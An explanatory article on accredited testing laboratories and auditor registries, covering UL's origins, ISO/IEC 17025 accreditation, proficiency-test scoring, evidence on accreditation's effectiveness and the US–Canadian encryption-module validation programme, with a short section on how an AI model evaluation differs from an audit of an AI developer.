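# Accredited testing laboratories and auditor registries for verifying AI systems

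## What accreditation, certification and registration mean

An accredited testing laboratory is one that an outside authority has assessed and found competent at particular tests. An auditor registry is a list, usually public, of the people or firms that an authority accepts as auditors of a certain kind. Makers of electrical goods, card-payment firms and companies that publish accounts all deal with one or the other, and legislators and standards bodies have begun to ask whether the same arrangement can work for artificial intelligence. Specialists call this work conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines it as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. What is assessed can be a product, a person, an organisation or a claim.

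Accreditation, certification and registration exist because a product's maker knows far more about it than the buyer does, and has a reason to call it safe. Someone buying an electric heater can't see the wiring and wouldn't know good wiring from bad. A regulator might be able to tell, but can't open every heater on the market. Both have to rely on someone else's word, and they have the least reason to trust the maker's.

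### A laboratory for fire insurers

Fire insurers in Chicago faced this difficulty in 1892, during construction of the World's Columbian Exposition, which opened the following year. Miles of electric wiring ran behind façades of jute and plaster, on a scale no city had yet matched. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. Their local associations then brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer and inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He had already urged that board to set up a system for testing equipment before it went on sale, but the board had refused. In Chicago he followed the fire patrols around the site and reviewed the wiring and alarms, and the insurers issued their policies based at least partly on his inspections.

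After the fair, Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with money from the insurers and some of the electrical manufacturers. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* puts the cost of his equipment at $350. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, was on an asbestos insulation paper that its manufacturer claimed would neither absorb water nor burn. According to Ellen Wernick's encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, the paper absorbed water, but Merrill could not make it burn. A buyer relying on the manufacturer's word could not have known that only the claim about burning would hold up when tested.

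Merrill's bureau published its first list of approved fittings and devices in 1898. In 1905 it began visiting factories, starting with a maker of fire extinguishers, to check that new units still met the requirements. By 1916 manufacturers' fees had completely replaced the insurers' money.

It is hard to tell how much good the early inspections did, since the accounts come mostly from UL (as Underwriters Laboratories became known) and don't quite agree. UL Research Institutes says the fair had no major electrical fire, while the authorised history says there were still some electrical fires, though not many. Neither account can show what would have happened without Merrill. His position does explain why accreditation came to matter. The insurers had their own reason to watch his work, because they would pay for the fires he failed to prevent. A shopper looking at a UL label has no such influence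 over the laboratory, so accreditation gives someone else the job of watching it on the shopper's behalf.

### From the standard to the user

In the modern system, one body writes a standard, an accreditation body accredits laboratories or auditors, and they assess products or companies. Other people then rely on the results. At each step, people vouch for something narrower than outsiders tend to assume.

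A standard sets out what counts as good enough and often how to measure it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a standard for water pipes, which might set the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. The committee that writes the standard doesn't test any pipes itself. Any gap it leaves in the standard affects every later step, however careful everyone else is. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe won't do so if it covers the cord but leaves out the heating element. A laboratory could apply that standard honestly and still pass a pot that starts a fire.

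An accreditation body assesses laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. When it accredits a laboratory, it vouches that the laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in the specific tests or assessments that the body examined, which are called the scope of accreditation. Accreditation for measuring leakage current, for example, does not show whether a laboratory is competent at chemical analysis. The body also does not vouch for any product that the laboratory has tested.

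A laboratory vouches only for the result of testing a particular sample by a particular method. The manufacturer has to vouch for the units the laboratory never tested, which is why Merrill's inspectors started going to factories.

The user of a certificate still has to decide whether to rely on it. A certificate conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC cautions that it provides no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself. UL replaced the word "approved" on its labels with "Listed and Inspected" in 1913, and it objects when companies advertise a product as "UL approved". The reason, according to a writer quoted in *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, is that only a government authority can approve or reject a product.

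Accreditation bodies mostly check one another. Each declares that it meets the international standard for its own work, and its peers send people to see whether it does. Until the end of 2025, two worldwide associations ran the agreements under which accreditation bodies recognise one another, one for laboratories and one mainly for certifiers. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced that a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over from both on 1 January 2026. No higher authority oversees this system of mutual inspection, though governments are involved in some places. In the European Union, accreditation by a national body counts as the last level of public control, according to *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies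 CEN and CENELEC. Elsewhere, an accreditation body's authority may rest on contracts or simply on the market's acceptance of it, so the word "accredited" means little unless the reader knows who granted the accreditation.

ISO/IEC also classifies assessments by the assessor's stake in the outcome. A maker that tests its own goods carries out a first-party assessment. A purchaser, or a regulator acting for consumers, carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. If an outside consultant acts on the maker's behalf and under its control, the assessment is still first-party.

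### One coffee maker, six activities

Suppose a company wants to sell an electric coffee maker with a heated plate.

Testing comes first. Laboratory staff run the machine by a set procedure and measure, for example, how hot the plate gets when the jug is empty or how much current leaks into the casing. They report the figures and may comment on whether the figures meet the standard, but they don't issue a certificate.

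An inspector looks at actual machines, such as a batch in a warehouse, and determines whether they conform to requirements. For example, the inspector may check that the plug is the right one and that the earth wire is clamped. Where a requirement is general ("adequately secured"), the inspector uses professional judgement, which makes inspection more subjective than testing. The finding normally covers only the machines examined or the lot they came from.

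An auditor visits the company that makes a coffee maker and gathers evidence on how far the company meets requirements fixed beforehand, but may never switch the machine on. The evidence might include complaint files, checks on suppliers, or the record of what happened when a batch last failed.

Certification follows, when a certifier independent of the manufacturer reviews the evidence, concludes that the coffee maker meets the standard, and issues a statement saying so. If the manufacturer issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suited to cases where failure carries little risk, or where penalties and recalls can deal with offenders. Certifiers repeat some of the checks at intervals and may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements.

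A certificate may cover a product, such as a coffee maker, or the manufacturer's management system, which is the way the company organises its work. Companies often display management system certificates as prominently as product certificates, but a factory with well-kept procedures can still make a coffee maker with a badly designed heating plate.

Accreditation applies to the laboratory that measured the coffee maker's plate and to the certifier that signed the certificate, never to the coffee maker itself. In the United States, one body, ANAB, accredits laboratories, inspectors and product certifiers, according to *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which owns ANAB.

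Registration is entry on a list. The certifier might add the coffee maker's model number to a public directory, so that a shop can confirm that the mark on the box is genuine. A list can also name assessors. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration keeps a list of private laboratories, including UL, that may certify products for use in workplaces. The agency audits the laboratories it recognises, so its list is informative. A list whose keeper takes a fee and checks nothing would look much the same from outside. In older American documents, "registration" often means the certification of a management system, as in the "ISO 9000 Registration" that UL began to offer in the 1980s.

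ISO and IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of assessing body.

| Activity | Standard for the body that does it | What that body produces |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Results for the samples it received |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | A finding on the items or batch it examined |
| Auditing and certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A certificate for a company's way of working |
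| Certifying products, processes or services | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate for the product, process or service |
| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 17011 | Recognition of a laboratory, inspector or certifier for named tasks |

Registration has no row because the keeper of a register writes its rules. The five standards resemble one another more than their numbers suggest. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* describes ISO/IEC 17065 as a set of requirements for competence, consistent operation and impartiality, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011* describes the accreditation standard in nearly the same words. These are all demands on the assessor. How hot a heating plate may get is a matter for a product standard, which somebody else has to write. (What ISO/IEC 17025 asks of a laboratory in detail comes in the next section.)

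The edition of a standard also matters. ISO (2026) lists a third edition of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, published in March 2026. According to UKAS, the British accreditation body, accreditations to the 2012 edition remain valid until 27 March 2029. Until then, two inspectors can both truthfully claim accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020 while working to different rules.

### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

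An AI evaluation differs from an AI audit in roughly the way that testing a coffee maker differs from auditing the factory that makes it, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system does or can do. To test whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, testers prepare a set of practice networks and connect the model to a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. They then let the model try many times and count its successes. The result applies to that version of the model in that harness, and a different harness might have given a different result.

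An audit examines evidence, usually about a company, against stated criteria. Suppose the company has promised to test its model before every release and to restrict who can copy it. To determine whether it kept those promises, the auditor asks for the dated test results and release records, compares the access logs with the policy, and interviews the people who signed off.

An audit of a developer can go well when an evaluation of its model goes badly, and vice versa. A developer may follow a weak safety plan exactly, and an auditor who checks its conduct against that plan will find nothing wrong. Or a model may do well in an evaluation, and the company may then change it and release the new version without testing it.

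Medical devices offer some precedent for wanting both. Under the EU's earlier medical device directives, notified bodies (organisations that member states designate to carry out legally required third-party assessments) expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment. CEN and CENELEC explain that nobody can test software exhaustively, so assessors had to examine how the company developed it and monitored it after sale. The current regulations no longer require this, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen another route. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to general-purpose AI models, which accept almost any text as input. But it assumes that assessors already know what a sound development process looks like, which is much less settled for frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general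 capability at the time) than for medical software.

Evaluation and auditing also need people with different skills. An evaluator has to design experiments and judge whether a failure means that the model lacks an ability or that the test harness broke. A test on dangerous biology needs biologists on the team. An auditor has to know which records ought to exist, how many to sample, and how to stay independent of the people who supply them.

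In The Korea Times (2026), James and Chase Malackowski describe this split among the firms that might audit AI developers under a new Illinois law, which requires yearly audits from 2028. They argue that the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a stated framework but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. The specialist evaluation laboratories have that expertise, they say, but test models rather than attest to compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would have to judge. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company and would presumably gain from the new profession they call for, so their account deserves some caution. Still, ISO and IEC made much the same distinction by setting separate standards for testing laboratories and management-system auditors.

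The line can't be absolute in practice. If a developer promises to "test for dangerous biological knowledge" and then asks its model ten textbook questions, an auditor who doesn't understand evaluation could see that dated results exist and record the promise as kept.

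## How a testing laboratory earns and keeps accreditation

A laboratory can keep excellent records of a test that it performs badly, so accreditation bodies send someone who knows the test to watch the staff carry it out. In most fields, they also have the laboratory measure samples without telling it the expected results.

ISO/IEC 17025 sets the requirements for testing laboratories, and each accreditation body has its own procedure for checking that laboratories meet them. *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes the procedure at the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), run by the US standards institute NIST. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) describes the British one. The two procedures follow much the same steps on different timetables.

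### From application to decision

A laboratory seeking accreditation first needs an accreditation body with a programme for its kind of test. NVLAP starts a programme when a law requires one or when an agency or company asks for one. The requester must name the standards or test methods that laboratories would use and estimate how many would apply. UKAS will consider a kind of test it has never accredited before, but it may have to run a development project first, which usually takes time and costs the applicant money.

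The firm applies by listing the tests it wants in its scope of accreditation. According to Leaman and Hackett, it must also submit an organisation chart, a description of the premises, the documents that govern how the laboratory works, and the record of its managers' latest review of that system. The firm names the people who will sign its reports and confirms that it owns an official copy of ISO/IEC 17025. It also pays a fee, because NVLAP covers its costs by charging the laboratories it assesses. A firm unsure whether it is ready can first ask UKAS for an informal visit, which normally takes one to four person-days, according to UKAS's *Pre-assessment*.

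An assessor then reads the documents. If they have serious gaps, NVLAP can make the firm fix them before anyone visits. NVLAP picks assessors whose experience matches the tests and sends the firm a short biography of each, so the firm can object to someone such as a former business partner.

The site visit normally lasts one to five days. NVLAP's assessors use checklists so that they examine each laboratory in much the same way. They inspect equipment and records, including records of staff training and competence checks, and interview the people who do the work. UKAS's (2022) overview of the process includes "vertical" and "horizontal" assessments. In a vertical assessment, the assessor picks one finished job, such as a test for lead whose result was sent to a customer, and traces it back through every step. In a horizontal assessment, the assessor checks a single requirement, such as calibration,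 across many jobs.

The assessor asks staff to run the test and watches them do it, which UKAS calls a witnessed assessment. When an analyst tests water for lead, the assessor checks whether she prepares the calibration solutions, handles the sample and takes the readings according to the written method, or uses a shortcut that has become customary in the laboratory. If the laboratory works at customers' premises, the assessor may go along.

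The visit ends with a meeting and a written report of any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. NVLAP gives the laboratory 30 days to respond to each one with an analysis of its root cause and evidence of the correction. If the assessor found a balance overdue for calibration, for example, the laboratory would have to get it calibrated and explain why nobody had noticed. If a correction needs more time, the laboratory can provide a plan with dates and names, but NVLAP won't grant a first accreditation until the laboratory has resolved every nonconformity. UKAS separates mandatory findings, which are clear breaches, from recommended improvements.

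Someone other than the assessor makes the final decision. At NVLAP, the programme's chief decides after a review of the documents, the visit report, the corrections and any proficiency-test results. At UKAS, the assessment team makes a recommendation to an independent decision-maker within the organisation, according to UKAS's *Gain accreditation*. The accreditation body then gives the laboratory a certificate and a scope, and publishes the scope. A customer should read the scope before the certificate, because only the scope shows which materials the laboratory may test and by which methods.

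### Keeping accreditation, or losing it

UKAS returns six months after granting accreditation, then carries out surveillance every year and a full reassessment every fourth year. NVLAP visits during the first year of accreditation and every two years after that. It may also make monitoring visits at any time, in response to a complaint or at random, sometimes without warning. In Ireland, INAB's *Accreditation Process* gives a laboratory two weeks to respond to a major nonconformity and four weeks for a minor one, which are shorter deadlines than NVLAP's.

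NVLAP can suspend a laboratory that persistently fails to meet the criteria. It tells the laboratory what it must do to be reinstated, and until then the laboratory may not mention its accreditation in the affected area. NVLAP can also revoke accreditation for some or all of a laboratory's scope. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal a proposed revocation, and an appeal to the director of NIST delays the revocation until the director decides. NVLAP posts suspensions and revocations on its website. A laboratory that has lost its accreditation may reapply from the beginning.

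The rules on what an accredited laboratory may print are milder. If a report mixes accredited and unaccredited results, NVLAP requires the laboratory to say so prominently at the start and to mark the unaccredited data. In every report that carries the NVLAP symbol, the laboratory must also warn the client not to use the report to claim that NVLAP or the US government has approved the product. These rules address the misreading that UL has long objected to.

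### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires of the work

The standard requires a laboratory to be impartial, but not independent of the manufacturer. NVLAP accredits manufacturers' in-house laboratories on the same terms as commercial ones. Every laboratory must identify anything that might bias its results, such as a sales manager who can overrule an analyst, and show how it removes or reduces that risk.

A laboratory must also define the competence each job needs, and train, supervise and authorise people accordingly. NVLAP judges the competence of each person who signs accredited reports. A laboratory that loses its only specialist in a method may therefore have to stop reporting accredited results by that method.

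The standard's most technical demands concern methods. If the laboratory uses a published standard method, it must first verify that it can perform the method properly. If it invents a method or changes a standard one, it must validate the method by gathering evidence that it measures what the customer needs to know. The water laboratory might add a known amount of lead to clean water and see how much the method recovers, then repeat the test with hard water, since dissolved minerals can interfere with the reading. It might also compare its results with those from a different, established method.

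Metrological traceability is a documented chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference, with each link adding some uncertainty. The reference is normally the International System of Units (SI). For instance, the water laboratory uses a balance calibrated with weights that a national measurement institute had calibrated. For the lead measurement, the laboratory can buy a certified reference material, a solution whose lead content an accredited producer has established. Where no link to the SI exists, Leaman and Hackett allow comparison with a widely used standard that is clearly specified and acceptable to everyone concerned. The SI has no unit for how well an AI model breaks into computer networks, so a laboratory testing for that would have to use such a standard.

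Measurement uncertainty describes how far the true value might be from the reported one. A laboratory estimates some of it from the scatter of repeated readings and the rest from other information, such as a calibration certificate. Suppose that in a water test, repeated readings contribute 0.3 micrograms per litre and calibration 0.4. If the two are independent, the laboratory adds their squares and takes the root, which gives √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. It would usually double that figure to 1.0 to cover about 95% of the plausible values. If it reports 9.6 micrograms per litre, the true value probably lies between 8.6 and 10.6, so the laboratory can't be sure that the water is within a legal limit of 10. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to have a documented rule for such cases.

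The laboratory must keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. They include the original readings, who took and checked them, and the date. If an analyst corrects a figure, the laboratory must keep the old one retrievable and record who changed it and when.

ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a specific level of accuracy. The water laboratory's results could have a wide uncertainty and still meet the standard, as long as the laboratory estimates that uncertainty honestly and the method is good enough for the customer's purpose.

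### Fixed and flexible scopes

A fixed scope lists each test, often down to the edition of the method. If the water laboratory has a fixed scope for lead and wants to add cadmium, it must apply for an extension. NVLAP then decides case by case whether to make another visit or require another proficiency test. UKAS can also treat a new location or a change of important equipment as an extension.

A flexible scope lets a laboratory make changes within set boundaries without asking the accreditation body first. If the boundary is "metals in drinking water by mass spectrometry", the laboratory could validate a method for cadmium, add cadmium to its own list of accredited tests, and start issuing accredited results the same week. At its next visit, the accreditation body examines how the laboratory made the change.

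Flexible scopes suit fields in which methods change faster than an accreditation body can visit, but they are harder to assess. As with a fixed scope, the body checks that the laboratory can perform named tests, but it must also check that the laboratory is good at developing and validating new ones and will recognise when a new test falls outside the scope. If the laboratory misjudges this, its customers may rely on accredited results for months before an assessor sees the method.

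### Scoring a proficiency test

A site visit shows how a laboratory works, but not whether its results are correct. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where such comparisons are available and appropriate. *Quantitative Metrics for Performance Monitoring of Software Code Analysis Accredited Testing Laboratories* describes accreditation as proof of competence and comparisons between laboratories as a demonstration of current performance.

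In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores what they report. The usual score is

z = (x − assigned value) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, the assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. Beyond 2 in either direction the laboratory gets a warning, and at 3 or more it fails.

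Suppose the organiser sends out water with an assigned value of 50 micrograms of lead per litre and sets σ at 2.5. A laboratory that reports 54 gets a score of (54 − 50) / 2.5 = 1.6 and passes. A result of 56 gives a score of 2.4, which is a warning, and a result of 58 gives 3.2, which is a fail.

The limits come from the normal distribution. If a competent laboratory's results scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of σ, about one in twenty will land more than 2σ away by chance, and fewer than three in a thousand more than 3σ away. Such a laboratory should expect about one warning when it reports twenty metals, so a single warning is weak evidence of a problem. NVLAP treats unsatisfactory participation in a proficiency test as a nonconformity, and will deny or suspend accreditation if the laboratory doesn't resolve it.

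All of this depends on the assigned value and σ, and an organiser can get both wrong. *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization of NORM* (Karfopoulos, Domingos and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from an exercise run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and Greece's atomic energy commission. In it, 31 laboratories measured two naturally radioactive materials, phosphate ore and phosphogypsum (a by-product of fertiliser manufacture). The organisers had no independently known answers, so they used a robust average of the laboratories' own results, which limits the effect of extreme values.

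For thorium-232 in the phosphogypsum, that average was 24.8 becquerels per kilogram. Most of the laboratories had inferred the thorium from other elements in its decay chain, which works only if processing has left the chain undisturbed. Two results came from a more specific technique, and both were 5.6. Karfopoulos and colleagues accept that the assigned value was probably biased, but suggest that σ and the assigned value's own uncertainty, both 9, were large enough to cover the bias. When an assigned value is this uncertain, the scoring rule divides a laboratory's deviation from it by the two figures combined, √(9² + 9²) or about 12.7, instead of by σ alone. A laboratory could therefore have passed with any result from zero to about 50, so a pass on that item is almost no evidence of competence.

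The exercise used a second score, zeta, to check whether a laboratory's stated uncertainty is believable. Zeta replaces σ with the combined uncertainty of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. Suppose the water laboratory that reported 54 claimed an uncertainty of 1, and the assigned value had an uncertainty of 0.5. Its zeta score would be 4 / √(1² + 0.5²), or about 3.6. The laboratory's result is close enough to the assigned value to pass on z, but its claimed uncertainty is much too small. Karfopoulos and colleagues found that laboratories generally had more trouble estimating their uncertainty than measuring the radioactivity.

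### Repeatability and reproducibility

When two laboratories disagree about the same water, one of them may be biased, or both may simply have readings that jump around. The ISO 5725 series of standards separates these. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator in one laboratory repeats the same method on identical material, with the same equipment, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories do so, each with its own staff and equipment. The two are related by

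reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The between-laboratory variance comes from whatever makes one laboratory's results consistently higher or lower than another's, such as a different batch of calibration solution or a different reading of an ambiguous instruction. To estimate it, an organiser has several laboratories each measure the same material several times. The scatter within each laboratory's results gives the repeatability variance. If there are real differences between the laboratories, their averages scatter by more than repeatability alone would explain, and the excess is the between-laboratory variance.

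Suppose the repeatability standard deviation for lead is 1.5 micrograms per litre and the between-laboratory standard deviation is 2. The variances, 2.25 and 4, add up to 6.25, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 2.5. An organiser could reasonably use that figure as σ, as in the example above. In 95% of cases, two single readings will differ by less than about 4.2 if they come from the same laboratory, and by less than about 7 if they come from different ones.

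A laboratory can reduce only one of these terms by repeating the same method. If it averages nine readings, the repeatability variance falls from 2.25 to 0.25, but the between-laboratory variance stays at 4, so the combined standard deviation falls only from 2.5 to about 2.1. The nine readings will look consistent, but a customer who sees only that laboratory's report cannot tell how far another laboratory's result would differ. Reducing the between-laboratory variance takes a better written method or a shared reference material, which usually requires laboratories to cooperate.

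### Recognition in other countries

Mutual recognition arrangements are meant to spare a manufacturer in Vietnam that sells toys in Germany from paying for the same test twice. The accreditation bodies that sign an arrangement inspect one another, and on that basis they accept that laboratories accredited by the others are as competent as those they accredit themselves, within their scopes. UKAS sometimes goes further and uses the local accreditation body to assess a laboratory's sites outside Britain.

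Recognition covers only the laboratory's competence, and a government may still accept only laboratories on its own list for a particular product. Leaman and Hackett add that NVLAP may run special programmes for US agencies in inherently governmental areas, and that some of these programmes fall outside the arrangements.

A new body is taking over the recognition arrangements. The laboratory association ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers, IAF, decided to merge in October 2019. Five years later they legally established their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, which admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025, according to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC. It adopted the short name Global ACI in April 2026. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* reports that a single recognition arrangement now replaces the two that ILAC and IAF ran. Global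 ACI's committees held their first full round of meetings in Prague that same April and were still working out their terms of reference. The Singapore accreditation body SAC says the old ILAC and IAF marks remain valid until the new one is fully in use.

### Whether accredited laboratories get better results

Accredited laboratories mostly don't do clearly better in proficiency tests than unaccredited ones. Steel and Turner reviewed seven papers on the question in *Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*, an undated set of slides from NIST. Six found little or no benefit. One of these, on trace cadmium in water, found no evidence that accreditation ensured good performance. Another looked at four proficiency schemes and found that laboratories with outside assessment did no better than those without. The seventh paper, by Morris and Macey in 2004, found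 a strong benefit.

In one of the six, *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test* (2008), Mathieson, Wood and colleagues drew 50 cases at random from a food-testing scheme's reports for 2006. Each case was a particular substance in a particular food. After they set aside the outliers (results far from all the others), accredited and unaccredited methods did equally well. But the unaccredited group had produced about twice the proportion of outliers.

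The radioactivity exercise looks similar, although Karfopoulos and colleagues conclude that accreditation didn't correlate with accuracy.

| Share of results | Accredited laboratories | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphate ore: value acceptable | 87% | 84% |
| Phosphate ore: value unacceptable | 6% | 14% |
| Phosphate ore: precision acceptable | 54% | 71% |
| Phosphogypsum: value acceptable | 79% | 76% |
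| Phosphogypsum: value unacceptable | 10% | 22% |
| Phosphogypsum: precision acceptable | 55% | 64% |

The two groups produced acceptable values at nearly the same rate, but the accredited laboratories had fewer than half as many bad failures. They did worse on precision, which here is largely an assessment of the stated uncertainty. The failure figures are limited evidence because each laboratory reported many substances, so one careless laboratory can account for several failures. One participant reported about twenty times the assigned value for uranium-238 and was also far too high on other substances, probably because it used the wrong units.

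Still, fewer gross errors is roughly what one would expect from accreditation. An assessor who checks calibration dates and makes someone review each report has a fair chance of catching a wrong unit or a swapped sample. The assessor can do much less about a small bias in the method, particularly if every laboratory in the field shares it.

Results from cancer testing are also mixed. Tack, Schuuring and colleagues (2018), in *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality*, followed laboratories that test for gene variants to determine whether a patient should get a particular drug. For two of the genes, KRAS and NRAS, they found no link between accreditation and a laboratory's overall score in 691 observations. Accredited laboratories did make 47% fewer errors in the first years after laboratories introduced the NRAS test, but the difference was no longer statistically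 significant when later years were included. For a third gene, EGFR, accredited laboratories made about 45% fewer errors over the whole period. Tack and colleagues infer that accredited laboratories are better at introducing new tests, which is plausible, but they ran many comparisons and a few favoured unaccredited laboratories. Practice also seems to matter, as laboratories that handled more KRAS samples a year made fewer errors, with a drop of 28% for each step up in volume. In a Shanghai gene-testing scheme described in *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing*, accreditation made no significant difference, but all 13 laboratories with earlier experience of such schemes got the top score in the first round, compared with one of the four newcomers.

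None of these studies assigned accreditation at random, and the unaccredited laboratories in them may not be typical. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, on tests for mould toxins, points out that many unaccredited laboratories know the requirements and may already work to similar standards, perhaps because they plan to apply. Westgard notes that laboratories that do badly also tend to leave proficiency schemes and stop offering the test. Both effects would hide some of the benefit of accreditation. Some of the data are also less reliable because the food scheme relied on participants to state whether their method was accredited.

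Another weakness of proficiency samples is that the staff usually know which samples they are. A laboratory can give them to its best analyst and run them twice. The scores then show the laboratory's best work, which may be better than its routine work for customers.

*Meta-audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections*, a critical review from 2015, compares food laboratories in the United States, where ISO accreditation is uncommon, with mainly accredited laboratories in Britain and the rest of Europe. In a US programme of more than 39,500 samples, laboratories missed over 5% of the food pathogens. The programme serving the mainly accredited laboratories had a similar failure rate. The review calls the American data an imperfect control because the samples and methods differed.

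Steel and Turner, writing about forensic laboratories, suggested that accreditation bodies put less weight on how a laboratory manages its work and more on its measured performance. They also suggested that laboratories take part in more comparisons and report the results. Since a laboratory has to pay to meet both kinds of requirement, they wanted research on which does more good.

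## Security-testing laboratories for encryption products and computer systems

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) in July 1995. Under the program, laboratories test encryption products for the US government, and officials read each report and decide whether the product has passed. A water laboratory's customer, by contrast, normally takes the laboratory's report as final.

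Until then, each government office had to judge encryption products without common requirements, and vendors had to support every office's evaluation, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). Now US federal agencies must use validated products wherever they need encryption to protect sensitive information, and Canada recommends them to its departments. NIST's overview *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, updated in April 2026, treats data encrypted by an unvalidated product as unprotected plain text. By then, NIST and its Canadian partner had validated over 5,000 modules, and more than 1,000 were still active.

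### From the vendor's contract to the public list

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and handles the keys. It can be a chip, a software library or a whole device, such as an encrypted USB drive. The vendor defines the module's boundary, and the validation covers only what is inside it.

The current US standard, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which covers 11 areas and has four security levels. Developers of software for ordinary computers usually aim for Level 1. Hardware at Level 2 must show when it has been tampered with, and at Level 3 it must also respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use abnormal voltage or temperature.

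A companion standard turns each requirement into an assertion that must be true of the module, a list of what the vendor must provide, and instructions for the tester. For example, if the assertion is that an operator can erase all the keys, the vendor describes the erase command, and the tester runs it and checks that the keys are gone. Written steps make two laboratories more likely to do the same test. They also direct the tester towards problems the committee had already thought of.

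The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. Besides the usual accreditation steps, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) requires each laboratory to keep at least two testers who have passed an exam of about a hundred questions and, after its first year, to submit at least two test reports a year. An applicant laboratory may also have to test a sample module so that officials can judge its competence from the report.

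The laboratory first tests the module's algorithms by giving it inputs with known correct outputs and comparing the results. The module's source of random numbers needs a separate validation. The laboratory then checks the remaining requirements. If it finds a fault, the vendor repairs the module and resubmits it, so outsiders seldom hear about failures. In the early 2000s, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the first 164 modules they tested. This is some of the better evidence that the testing is useful, although it doesn't show how many flaws the laboratories missed.

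When the laboratory is satisfied, it sends its report to the two authorities and pays NIST's fee, presumably passing the cost on to the vendor. In 2026 the fee for a full submission is between $16,000 and $19,000, depending on the security level, up from $8,000 to $10,000 in October 2019. Government reviewers then send comments, and the laboratory consults the vendor and replies, until the reviewers have no more questions. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to reply, the authorities put the module on hold, and after 180 days they normally drop it. A module that passes receives a certificate number and an entry in a public database, which records the exact version and configuration that the laboratory tested.

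| Step | Who does the work | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accrediting the laboratory | NVLAP, with assessors from the CMVP | The laboratory | NVLAP, on the CMVP's recommendation |
| Testing the module | The laboratory | The vendor | The laboratory, on whether the module is ready to submit |
| Reviewing the report | NIST and the Canadian Centre | The laboratory pays NIST; Canada charges nothing | NIST and the Canadian Centre |
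| Investigating a flaw found later | Both authorities and the laboratory | The vendor, for any retest | Both authorities |

Because the authorities read every report, they can also grade the laboratories. NIST gives a laboratory one penalty point for a basic error, such as a missing document, and up to five if a module turns out to have a security flaw or the laboratory has misrepresented it. If a laboratory reaches 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that NVLAP suspend its accreditation for this work. Customers of the water laboratory have no comparable record of how often its reports were wrong.

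### The queue in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules. Vendors had kept nine of the names private. The other 172 were at these stages:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Awaiting payment | 3 |
| Waiting for review to start | 13 |
| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 52 |
| Authorities considering the answers | 19 |
| Awaiting resubmission | 13 |
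| Final checks | 3 |

More modules were still at the laboratories. *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), from sec-certs, a project that archives certification records, counted 233 in June. Vendors list them voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

Few modules now wait long for a reviewer. Of the 13 still waiting, nine had joined the queue since late October. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025, and NIST doesn't say why. The wait was much longer a year earlier. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records 250 days before review began in February 2026, and 341 days from joining the list to the final checks. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors get validated, gives an even longer government waiting time of 728 days for May 2024.

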